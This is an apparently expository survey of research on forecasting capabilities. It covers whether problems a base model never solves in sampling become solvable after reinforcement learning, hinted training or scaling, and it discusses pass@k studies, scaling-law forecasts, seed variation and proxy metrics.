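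Newly solved problems can be a small share of a benchmark even when forecasts for the problems the base model never solved are much less accurate. Qwen2.5-7B solved 96.2% of MATH500 within 256 attempts, which leaves 19 problems. If the trained model solved five of them, those five would be 1% of the benchmark, but a forecast that all 19 would stay unsolved would be wrong for about a quarter of them.

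The length of training matters too. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The figures are percentages:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
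| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the test improvement at k = 1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss at k = 256 came later. However, three of the six algorithms in the same experiment ended level with the base model or slightly above it on the test problems at k = 256, scoring 69.2% to 69.7%.

Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the base model could already have written the trained model's solutions. They measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model gives a text a high average probability per token. On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more typical answers. But an average can hide one very unlikely token. In a 1,000-token solution, a single token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only 1.4% but makes the solution a million times less likely.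 So the perplexity results can't show that sampling would have found solutions to the problems the base model never solved.

### Reports that training adds problems

Liu, Diao and colleagues, who developed ProRL, reported in 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning enlarges the set of problems a model can solve. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* later reported that ProRL was 2.1 points behind its base model at k = 128, but that comparison used competition mathematics, which the base model already knew well.

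Differences in the tasks studied may explain much of the disagreement. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pre-training had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Pre-training usually does cover standard mathematics and programming benchmarks heavily. A trained model is therefore most likely to solve a task its base model never solved in sampling if the task was rare in pre-training and the training set contains somewhat easier problems of the same kind.

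### Entries and losses

Two models can solve the same number of problems without solving the same ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, therefore followed individual problems through training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems from MATH for 20 passes, with eight answers per problem in each pass. They tested it on 976 problems from AIME 2025, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. The base model had failed 265 of these in all 256 attempts, and the table shows how many the trained model then solved, again with 256 attempts per problem:

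| Correct answers required | After 2 passes | After 20 passes | At any of six checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 70 (26.4%) | 38 (14.3%) | 134 (50.6%) |
| At least 2 | 27 (10.2%) | 17 (6.4%) | 64 (24.2%) |
| At least 5 | 3 (1.1%) | 3 (1.1%) | 11 (4.2%) |

The error rate of the same forecast on the same problems thus ranges from 1% to 51%. At the end of training, only one of the 265 problems reached ten correct answers, or a pass rate of about 4%. The zero count was therefore an almost completely reliable way to predict which problems the trained model would solve on its first attempt.

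After the same training, the model no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems the base model had solved. The total number of solved problems fell by a net 114, and comparing totals would have shown only this decline.

Some of the movement in both directions is luck. If a problem's pass rate has not changed, its correct answers are equally likely to fall among the base model's 256 samples or the trained model's. The chance that all c of them fall among the trained model's samples is

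C(256, c) / C(512, c)

which is 50% for one correct answer, 25% for two and 3% for five. A problem that enters the solved set with one correct answer is therefore weak evidence of learning. If training had changed no pass rates at all, resampling would on average have produced as many entries as losses. Chance is a poor explanation for the heavier losses, since 32 of the lost problems had at least five correct answers from the base model.

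Chen, Zheng and colleagues also report that 68 problems were in the solved set at two consecutive checkpoints, which they think is hard to explain by lucky sampling. But every checkpoint is compared with the same base samples, and those may have been unlucky. A problem with a constant pass rate of 0.5% has a 28% chance of no success in 256 attempts. If the base model had no success on such a problem, the problem would still appear in the solved set at most of the later checkpoints, even without any learning.

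Formatting may account for more of the entries. For its main results, the paper accepts any boxed answer in a response, and those scores imply that the base model solved about 766 problems, 55 more than the count above. If the count of 711 relied on a stricter rule for finding answers, the base model had already solved some of the problems counted as unsolved.

Further training on problems the model can already solve is a plausible cause of the losses. A problem with a pass rate of one in eight already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 100%, so more training on it can't add to the set of solved problems, but it can make the model's answers less varied. Chen, Zheng and colleagues call this *overtraining*. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on Minerva Math and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

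To test this explanation, they trained only on problems where all eight answers were wrong. GRPO gets no training signal from such a group, so their version gives every wrong answer a reward of −1, which shifts probability from those answers to others. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on two benchmarks. The base model could probably have solved many of these training problems with more samples, though. If its pass@256 on a problem is 90%, it will still give eight wrong answers in a row 93% of the time.

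The final method also trains, at lower weights, on problems with one to three correct answers out of eight, and skips the rest. It matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks tested. The largest gain, ten points on AIME 2025, amounts to three problems, and the others were at most 0.4 points. Each method had only one training run, so the results are better evidence that developers can avoid the losses than that they can get models to solve many new problems.

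### Finishing, reliability and reach

A trained model can also appear to solve new problems because it finishes its answers within the length limit. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published RL models with the models they had started from, all of which already wrote long reasoning before answering. Each model answered each problem eight times under several length limits. Yang divides the change in pass@1 into three parts:

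- *Finishing* is the part due to completing more answers within the limit.
- *Reliability* is the part due to being right more often in completed answers.
- *Reach* is the part due to problems on which the base model completed all eight answers and got every one wrong.

For the first two parts, let f be the share of answers that a model completes and a the share of completed answers that are correct. Then

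finishing = (f_RL − f_base) × a_RL

reliability = f_base × (a_RL − a_base)

Suppose the base model completes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. If the trained model completes 90% and gets 60% of those right, it scores 54%. Completing more answers accounts for 18 points of the 24-point gain (0.3 × 0.6), and getting more of the completed answers right accounts for the other 6 (0.6 × 0.1).

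Yang corrects reach for luck, because a model can easily fail all eight samples on a problem it sometimes solves. The corrected figure is the trained model's score on problems the base model always got wrong, minus the base model's score on problems the trained model always got wrong.

At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in scores. Giving the base models more tokens removed much of the advantage this gave the trained models. On problems where the trained models had done better at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the base models 44% at that limit, but the base models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. At the length limits used in training, the source of the gain depended on how often the base model already finished. In 16 of the 20 pairs, the base model completed at least 93% of its physics answers, and the trained models gained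 an average of 3.2 points from reliability and 0.2 from finishing. In the other four pairs, they gained an average of 0.2 points from reliability and 7.8 from finishing.

Average reach on physics was only 0.3 points, and no model exceeded 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. In the 18 smaller pairs, the trained models solved 14% of the physics problems that their base models had got wrong eight times, and 23% with 24 more attempts. But the base models also solved 11% of the problems that the trained models had got wrong eight times, and 27% with the extra attempts. Most of the apparent errors in a zero-count forecast from eight samples are therefore probably due to the small number of samples.

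Yang then examined 121 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. Given 56 more attempts per problem, the base model solved 87 of them. Another 22 no longer qualified when Yang generated new answers, and nine differed only in the form of the answer. That left three real cases. A check of 23 others found two more, for a total of five in 144. Two of the five came from ProRL v2, which had trained for 3,000 steps on data that included science problems. But across all the models, the number of training steps did not predict reach.

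The low figures depend partly on how Yang treats unfinished answers. If the base model never solved a problem but left at least one of its eight answers incomplete, Yang counts any gain on that problem as finishing or reliability. Such problems accounted for about a tenth of the gain where the base model usually finished and a third where it often did not. With 64,000 tokens, the base models still solved fewer than half of the problems in this group that the trained models had solved. If Yang had counted them all as unsolved, the reach of ProRL v2 would have been 6.7 points, but none of the other models checked would have exceeded 2 points.

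Yang also looked for the steps that made the trained models' answers correct. On 28 problems that a base model solved in one to four of eight attempts, a language model identified 26 decisive steps, and a second search found all of them in the base model's other answers. In 17 of the 26 cases, the base model had written the step in a wrong answer but failed to carry it through. The base model had solved each of these problems at least once, but the result shows how a model can have the parts of a solution and still usually fail to complete it.

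### Parts without the whole

Suppose a solution requires 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It then writes a correct solution with probability 0.5^20, or about one in a million, and 10,000 samples would include no correct solution 99% of the time. If training on easier problems raised the success rate of each step to 80%, the pass rate would rise to 1.2%. At 95% per step, it would be 36%. The model could improve its per-step success rate this way without receiving a reward on the original problem.

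Real steps are not independent. A model that makes one mistake may be more likely to make another, or it may correct the first. If the model could detect every failed step and retry it once, each step would succeed 75% of the time and the pass rate would be three in a thousand instead of one in a million. The example still explains why we can't tell from a zero count whether a model lacks a necessary skill or has all the skills but performs them unreliably.

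Qu proposes two measurements to separate these cases. *Full-solution support* is the pass@k of the base model at the largest affordable k. The other measurement, *atomic primitive coverage*, tests the component skills. The forecaster divides a known solution into steps, gives the model the correct intermediate result, tells it which operation to perform next and records how often it succeeds. The lowest success rate among the steps is the problem's score, since one missing skill is enough to block the solution. The two measurements define three regimes:

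| Full-solution support | Component skills | Regime | What Qu expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Amplification | Reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more frequent |
| Low | High | Composition-limited | Reinforcement learning works if complete solutions appear during training; otherwise the model needs examples, a curriculum or intermediate rewards |
| Low | Low | Acquisition-limited | The model first needs to learn the missing skills |

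If a model solves complete problems but fails the component tests, Qu recommends checking the tests. The model may be using another method or may have memorised the answers. The regimes have no natural boundaries, so the forecaster must set them before training, taking into account the number of training samples.

Qu's experiments used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, which turns 48210 into 82104. The other adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, which turns 82104 into 12104. Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1B learned each operation separately and performed both almost perfectly, but none solved any test problems that combined them. After GRPO, both Qwen models still solved none, and only Gemma, which had solved a few of its training problems, improved.

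Accumulated small errors can't explain these failures. With 99% accuracy on each operation and independent errors, a model would complete four operations in a row 96% of the time. The models could perform each operation when told to, but could not chain them without help. After 100 worked examples of combined operations, the three models had pass rates of 4.6%, 6.4% and 54.8%, and GRPO raised these to 31.1%, 45.2% and 97.9%.

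The experiments provide weaker evidence about whether testing component skills improves the forecast. Nine checkpoints had no success on the test problems before GRPO. Three of them had mastered both operations and six lacked one. The only checkpoint that improved was among the three, as the framework would suggest, but a checkpoint picked at random from the nine would also have had a one-in-three chance of being in that group.

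The component test also gave false negatives. Another three checkpoints were trained on 300 worked combinations but never on the second operation alone. They scored 0% to 1% on that operation in isolation, yet used it correctly in some complete solutions. GRPO raised their pass rates to between 17% and 40%. Qu therefore does not claim that adding component tests to full-solution support improves prediction.

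Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result, which Qu also discusses. They taught models individual functions f and g but withheld the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and the models applied this ability in new settings. The two sets of results are compatible if Yuan and colleagues' models occasionally found a correct combination during training, as Gemma did but the two Qwen models apparently did not.

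The component test is harder to apply to ordinary mathematics problems because a problem can have several solutions with different steps. Qu suggests another test that doesn't require naming the skills. The forecaster gives the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measures how often it completes the rest. A large improvement suggests that the model can finish the solution but could not have found those first steps alone.

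### Help from a stronger model

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, ran a similar test on natural problems. Qwen3-1.7B had failed 147 of 2,000 competition problems in all 64 attempts. A much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote step-by-step solutions, and Zhu and Han showed the smaller model different amounts of each one as a hint:

| Share of the solution shown | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
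|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@8 | 2.2% | 34.0% | 53.6% | 72.3% | 85.4% |

Given the first quarter of the solution as a hint, the model had a one-in-three chance of solving a problem within eight attempts, so many of these problems were not far beyond its ability. Results with larger hints are harder to interpret because those hints may give away most of the answer. Even without a hint, pass@8 was 2.2%, so some of the problems had a pass rate above zero and the model had failed them in the first 64 attempts by chance.

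Zhu and Han also trained the model with ordinary GRPO on all 2,000 problems. Among the 147 unsolved ones, the share with a correct answer in eight attempts (pass@8) rose to about 24% within 400 steps and was no higher after 1,200. Zhu and Han describe these 147 problems as wasted under ordinary training, but a forecast that the model would solve none of them would have been wrong for up to a quarter. One reason may be that training sampled about 600 answers to each problem, nearly ten times as many as the original test.

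Their alternative trained the model only on 128 of the unsolved problems, with hints that became shorter as it improved:

1. Each problem starts with the whole solution as its longest permitted hint.
2. At each visit, the program picks a hint length at random, from nothing up to the longest permitted, and the model writes eight answers.
3. If at least half of the answers are correct, that length becomes the new maximum for the problem.
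4. The maximum never rises again, so the model gradually practises more without hints.

They tested the results on 22 other problems that Qwen3-1.7B had failed 64 times. The figures are pass@1 in percent, averaged over eight answers per problem:

| Model | Before training | GRPO on 2,000 problems | Shrinking hints on 128 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.6 | 23.9 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0 | 16.5 | 23.3 |

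The hints helped, but most of the improvement also occurred without them. The zero-count forecast did much worse here than in the study by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, where only one of 265 problems reached a pass rate of 4%. The filter may explain part of the difference, since a problem that the base model can occasionally solve is more likely to go unsolved in 64 samples than in 256. Zhu and Han also trained for about 77 passes instead of 20, and their test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 22 test problems.

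*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses pass@k to find problems near or beyond the limit of the model's ability, adds teacher guidance on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models.

Guidance during training does not always help a model solve new problems. In Yang's training experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model received hints about the physical set-up of problems that it almost never solved. The hints raised the share of correct statements about the set-up from 55% to 92% during training. On new problems without hints, the model scored only one point higher than after plain reinforcement learning, a difference well within the margin of error. Training on a teacher's full derivations left it five points worse. These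 runs lasted at most 60 updates, compared with 1,200 steps for Zhu and Han, so the benefit might have carried over to new problems with longer training.

### When a zero count is informative

Under reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers, a zero count is informative if the forecaster has drawn many more samples than training will. Suppose pass rates across a set of problems follow the beta distribution used earlier as an example, with α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, and training draws eight answers per problem in each of 20 passes, or 160 in total. Even if pass rates never improve, a problem with no success so far may still earn a reward:

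| Base-model samples, all wrong | Chance of at least one correct answer in 160 training samples |
|---|---|
| 64 | 45% |
| 256 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% |

The percentages would differ for another mix of problems, and the model may not learn a problem from one reward. The table shows why 64 failures are weak evidence against improvement, while 10,000 make it unlikely that training will directly reinforce a correct answer to that problem. The model could still improve indirectly by training on easier problems that use the same steps, so a forecaster should sample the training problems as well as the test problems. If the base model fails them all in thousands of attempts, as the two Qwen models probably would have in Qu's experiment, a forecast of no improvement is much safer.

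A zero count is only weak evidence that a model will still fail a problem after training that doesn't require it to find a complete solution itself. Dense rewards let a model learn from wrong answers, although Clay and colleagues found that this can fail too. Demonstrations give the model the solution it couldn't find. Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on a stronger model's reasoning, solved more problems than its base model at every k they tested, whereas models trained from the same base with reinforcement learning did not. A curriculum can lead the model to the solution by starting with easier versions of the problem.

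An evaluator checking whether someone could teach a model a dangerous ability usually can't assume that person would use only sparse rewards. So if the evaluator has correct solutions, testing the model with parts of them may be more useful than drawing thousands more unaided samples.

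## Predicting larger or longer-trained models

A larger model trained from scratch doesn't start from a smaller model's weights, so the smaller model's rare successes can help predict the larger model's performance only if success rates rise regularly with scale. Forecasters can then extrapolate from the success rates of several small models.

### The GPT-4 coding forecast

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind. Before GPT-4 had finished training, its developers predicted how often it would solve the 164 Python problems in HumanEval. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), they extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, using the formula

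−mean(log p) = a·C^(−k)

where p is a model's pass rate on a problem, C is its training compute, and a and k are positive constants. As C grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the pass rates approach 100%.

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the formula only works for problems that small models solve at least occasionally. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. OpenAI also warned that performance on a single problem sometimes gets worse with scale.

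The 15 excluded problems most resemble a task on which models perform at chance, so this success gives little evidence about whether emergence can be predicted. Snell and colleagues class it as a forecast of performance after an ability has emerged. OpenAI also did not disclose the full method, so others had to find out whether small models' pass rates are useful for prediction elsewhere.

### PassUntil's scaling law

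Hu and colleagues made the first open attempt in 2023. They trained two series of seven models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code alone and the other on a mixture of code and text. They measured the pass rates of the six smaller models with PassUntil, which keeps sampling answers to a task until one passes, and used those rates to forecast the largest model's.

Their forecast rests on the known regularity that a model's loss falls as a power of its size. Suppose a problem has one main solution, and the loss on its i-th token is c_i·N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters. Loss is the negative logarithm of probability, so the model writes that token with probability exp(−c_i·N^(−α)). Multiplying over all the tokens gives the pass rate

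p = exp(−c·N^(−α))

where c is the sum of the c_i. Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line:

log(−log p) = log c − α log N

The derivation assumes that one solution dominates, that a perfect model would write it with certainty, and that every token improves at the same speed α. Real problems violate all three assumptions to some degree, so the case for the law depends on how well it fits the data.

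The law also explains how steady progress can look like a jump. If a problem has a pass rate of 0.1% and α = 0.3, making the model ten times larger multiplies −log p by 10^(−0.3), or about one half, which raises the pass rate to 3.1%. Two more tenfold increases raise it to 18% and then 42%. Someone who tried each such problem once would see almost no successes with the smallest model and many with the largest.

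Hu and colleagues fitted the line to the average pass rate of the whole benchmark. Because problems improve at very different times, they also fitted each problem separately and added up the forecasts. From the smallest model to the one with 1.5 billion parameters, the measured rate on one HumanEval problem rose from 0.4% to 80%. On another, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the rate reached only 0.8%. For problems with too few successes to fit a line, Hu and colleagues predicted the loss on a reference solution and converted it to a pass rate, using the relation between the two on easier problems.

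These are the forecasts for the 2.4-billion-parameter model, in percent:

| Task | Training data | Actual pass rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast from single problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.99 | 6.55 | 5.99 |
| HumanEval | Code and text | 4.28 | 5.19 | 4.40 |
| Date Understanding | Code and text | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Emoji Movie | Code and text | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

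The paper's headline result, a deviation of 0.05%, is in the first row and is the best of the four. On Emoji Movie, which asks for a film title given a string of emojis, the problem-by-problem forecast was 19% too high and did worse than the simpler forecast.

The forecasts also extrapolated only a short distance. The largest model used for fitting had about 40% of the target's training compute, whereas OpenAI had extrapolated across a thousandfold increase in compute. On Date Understanding and Emoji Movie, the target model still failed more than 99% of the time. Predicting its very low success rate from even lower ones is impressive as measurement, but no task went from chance level to reliable success between the models used for fitting and the target.

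### Curves that bend

The straight line failed on another set of tasks, BIG-Bench's "unnatural in-context learning", in which the prompt shows a few examples of an odd pattern, such as a date rewritten as !10!22!2015!, and the model must continue it. Hu and colleagues used 20 questions from each of eight tasks. On five of them, log(−log p) fell faster and faster as the models grew, which they call *accelerated emergence*. A straight line fitted to the small models would therefore have underestimated p for the larger ones. The other three tasks lacked one or two data points for the smallest models.

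One possible cause is that a model has several ways to solve a problem, and one that rarely works in small models improves faster with size. Suppose the first method has −log p = 5 in the smallest model and improves with α = 0.1, while the second starts at 10 and improves with α = 0.5. Their pass rates in the smallest model are 0.7% and 0.005%. If a model always uses the better method, it uses the first until it is more than five times the size of the smallest model, and every measurement up to that point lies on a straight line. Extending the line to a model 100 times the size of the smallest predicts a pass rate of 4%, but the second method gives 37%.

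Hu and colleagues prove that competing methods bend the curve this way and that multi-step reasoning bends it the other way. When the steps of a solution improve at different speeds, the slowest eventually limits overall progress, so a straight line predicts too much improvement. They fitted a curve that assumes two competing methods to the five tasks, and it followed the data better than the line did. But the curve had more free parameters, and they fitted it after seeing all the results. They describe their check of the explanation as superficial.

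The researchers left out multiple-choice scoring because a guessing rate of 25% would hide improvements of a few in 100,000. They also removed 9 of 50 open questions about films, mostly because the title was a common word such as "it", which small and large models wrote equally often by accident.

Later work supports part of this approach. Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis of repeated attempts showed that a benchmark's average depends strongly on its mix of difficulties, which is a good reason to fit problems separately. The evidence for reliable scaling laws for tasks is weaker. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues in which only a minority of such laws extrapolated reliably.

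### Fine-tuning instead of sampling

Snell and colleagues tackled the case that Hu and colleagues could not, in which small models score no better than chance. Their starting point was that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data makes it appear in weaker models still. They describe a task's score by

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pre-training loss, B is the chance level and A is the slope after emergence. The score stays flat until the loss drops below E, the *emergence point*. The forecast has four steps:

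1. Take several checkpoints of a small model, all at chance on the task.
2. Fine-tune each one on different amounts of training data, from the full set down to a few hundred examples or fewer.
3. Fit the curve E(D) = k(log D)^α + C, which describes how the emergence point moves with the number of examples D.
4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is the predicted emergence point without fine-tuning.

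They fitted the curve to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The tasks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GSM8K (word problems), CommonsenseQA, and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). The table gives the error in *nats*, the unit of loss, when they used all the small checkpoints. The next column shows how far ahead in training compute the method still worked. The last column gives the number of fine-tuning runs, based on the checkpoints and data amounts listed for each task.

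| Task | Error (nats) | Reach | Fine-tuning runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 4.3 times | 78 |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 3.9 times | 104 |
| CoLA | 0.064 | 2.3 times | 189 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | 1.9 times | 153 |

Snell and colleagues count a forecast as successful if it falls within 0.1 nats of the true point. The losses they read off for LLaMA 2 differ by 0.1 nats between the 13- and 34-billion-parameter models, so a successful forecast could be wrong by a factor of about 2.6 in model size. That is a large error for forecasts that reach ahead by a factor of two to four, but the actual errors in the table are smaller.

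The method can also be sensitive to which examples are sampled. For each amount of data, they drew two random samples of examples. On CommonsenseQA, using only one sample gave an error of 0.035 nats, while using only the other gave an error of 1.56 nats, which makes the prediction useless.

Fine-tuning measures how a model responds when its weights change, which sampling doesn't. On MMLU, neither changing the number of worked examples nor training a prompt prefix moved the emergence point. Low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts how the weights can change, moved it about as far as full fine-tuning did, even in its most restricted form. These results make it doubtful that better prompting during sampling could reveal the same information. Predicting from fine-tuning also works on multiple-choice tasks and on tasks where no sample is ever correct.

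This method requires training examples for the task as well as computation. MMLU has no proper training set, so Snell and colleagues trained on its test questions and evaluated on the validation set. An evaluator worried about a dangerous ability would have to collect examples of it and teach it to a model, whereas repeated sampling needs only questions and a verifier.

Two further tests show possible uses of the method. One compared pre-training corpora. OpenLLaMA has a second version trained on different data, and the method correctly predicted that ability on MMLU would emerge at a higher loss, and so earlier, in that version than in the first. The other used APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters scored between 0.04% and 0.16%. The method predicted that the ability to solve them would emerge at about 325 billion parameters,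 with a range of 250 to 500 billion, or 225 to 830 billion under another way of estimating the uncertainty. No LLaMA 2 model of that size was available to check this prediction.

The two studies have no task in common, so they can't show whether fine-tuning or sampling gives the better forecast. APPS would have suited a direct comparison because the scores on it are low but not zero, and the answers are programs that tests can check.

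### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A flat average can hide a lot of movement. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, evaluated 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by how well the models below the emergence threshold did on them. They scored each answer by

−(1 − p_c)²

where p_c is the probability of the correct option as a share of all the listed options. A perfect answer scores 0, and an even guess among four options scores −0.56.

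As scale increased, performance on the easiest questions rose, fell, and then rose again without another drop, while performance on the hardest questions fell before rising. These trends roughly cancelled out until performance on the easiest questions began its final rise, and at about that point overall accuracy started to increase sharply. Wu and Lo found this pattern, to different degrees, on all six multiple-choice tasks they examined for emergence.

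An invented task with equal numbers of easy and hard questions shows what a forecaster would see:

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Second | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Third | 35% | 15% | 25% |
| Largest | 60% | 40% | 50% |

Because each question has four options, the first three average scores look like guessing. Fitting each question separately would show the changes that the averages hide, but the forecast would still be wrong. A line through the first two models' scores on the hard questions predicts that accuracy will soon fall to near zero, but it later rises fourfold.

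Performance on hard questions can get worse as models grow because small models first learn a plausible wrong answer. One MMLU question asks where heat "doesn't flow from". Small models gave the correct option an average probability of 18%, the lowest of the four, and gave 29% to the option that would be right without the negation. Drawing more samples from such a model would only give a more precise estimate of how often it makes this mistake.

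Wu and Lo used the pattern to build a forecasting method called *Slice-and-Sandwich*. It divides the questions into three groups by difficulty. Using only models below the emergence threshold, it fits one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group, then averages the two curves and converts the result to accuracy. On MMLU, it predicted the rise in accuracy, while the usual S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy did not. They also reported good forecasts on arithmetic and on questions in Persian.

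However, this forecast relied on knowledge of the outcome. Wu and Lo placed the threshold by hand where accuracy visibly jumped. They also chose the shapes of the curves, a fifth-degree polynomial for easy questions and a second-degree one for hard questions, to match patterns they had already seen. A forecaster with only small models does not know where accuracy will jump and has not seen those patterns.

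### Different seeds, different abilities

Most scaling studies train one model of each size, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. In one experiment, they trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, but at many sizes they split into two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed.

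As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common outcome, which a researcher with one run will probably see, jumped from failure to success. The same task could show a smooth curve or a sudden breakthrough, depending on the seed. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them.

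Retraining a large language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5-0.5B, randomly reset its last attention layer and output layer 80 times, and trained each version on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. The versions fell into two clusters, one scoring near 0% on MMLU and the other 25% or above. All the versions of a model three times larger scored around the guessing rate or better. This is weaker evidence about abilities than it sounds, because the versions shared most of their pre-trained weights and the clusters differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format.

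In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary pre-training runs using Pythia, which provides ten seeds at each of several sizes, with checkpoints throughout training. In one test, the model is given a repeated sequence of numbers and has to predict the next one. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to do this by the end of training, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the time varied between seeds of the same size.

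This also matters for forecasts about longer-trained models, because the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. A very small probability can still have grown tenfold before the jump, so the result doesn't rule out an early warning, but the warning may come only shortly before the jump. Sampling has no advantage here, because the probability of a one-token answer can be read directly from the model's output.

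The jump came when certain attention heads learned which parts of the earlier text to attend to. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the checkpoint before it, which recovered most of the missing performance. They tested simple abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters, mainly using a single prompt for each ability.

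Differences between seeds can mislead a forecaster. Suppose that 30% of the seeds at some size acquire an ability and then solve the task 80% of the time, while the rest solve it once in 10,000 attempts. The average pass rate over seeds is 24%, but no individual model has a pass rate near that. A forecaster with only one model will probably have a seed that lacks the ability. Drawing 100,000 samples from it would give a fairly precise estimate of its 0.01% pass rate, but that estimate would be almost useless for predicting the next seed's pass rate. With ten seeds, there is a 97% chance that at least one has the ability.

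The problem grows when the forecaster compares sizes. Suppose the chance of acquiring the ability rises steadily, from 20% to 50% to 80% at three successive sizes. With one run at each size, a larger model will still do worse than a smaller one 20% of the time. The most likely patterns are a jump at the second size and a jump at the third, with a 32% chance each. Hu and colleagues had one model per size in each series, and Snell and colleagues took all their small checkpoints for a task from a single training run, so neither could measure this source of error.

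### Forecasts that need no samples

Patel and colleagues avoid sampling by giving the candidate model a finished solution written by an expert or a stronger model. At each token, they measure, for example, whether the solution's next token is among the candidate's five most likely predictions and how uncertain the candidate's prediction is. Combining ten such measurements with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 *proxy metrics*, all from a single pass through the text. They reason that a model that can't yet finish a solution may already assign high probability to many of the steps in it.

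They first used the metrics to rank 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks. They used four of the benchmarks to learn how to combine the metrics, then tested the combination on the other two. The predicted rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the real ones, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. The best single metric chosen this way reached only 0.54, so the result depends on having other benchmarks with known scores to learn the combination from.

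Their other two tests are closer to forecasting across scale. In one, they used models with 4 to 90 million parameters to predict which of 25 pre-training corpora would produce the best 1-billion-parameter model. The proxies ranked the corpora as well as direct evaluation did, with about a ten-thousandth of the compute. In the other, they used early checkpoints to predict the accuracy of later ones across an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of existing methods. This extrapolates further than Snell and colleagues did, but the two targets differ. A good estimate of later accuracy does not necessarily identify when performance on a task rises above chance.

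Like the likelihood signals that Duan tested on single problems, the method needs good solutions and can underrate a model that solves problems differently.

Other forecasts use activity inside the model. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* used the activity of attention heads as a warning sign, and the experiments on such heads help explain why this could work. The paper's forecasts were recorded in advance, so the error in the predicted lead time was easy to see. Among the sampling forecasts across scale, only OpenAI's was also clearly recorded in advance, and it excluded the hardest problems.

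### What a sampling forecast would need

As in a test on post-training, the forecaster would have to fix the tasks, the sampler and the rule in advance. The pool should keep problems with no successes, since leaving them out removes the cases where a forecast is most needed. Someone other than the forecaster should evaluate the larger model, so that nobody can move the threshold after seeing where accuracy jumped.

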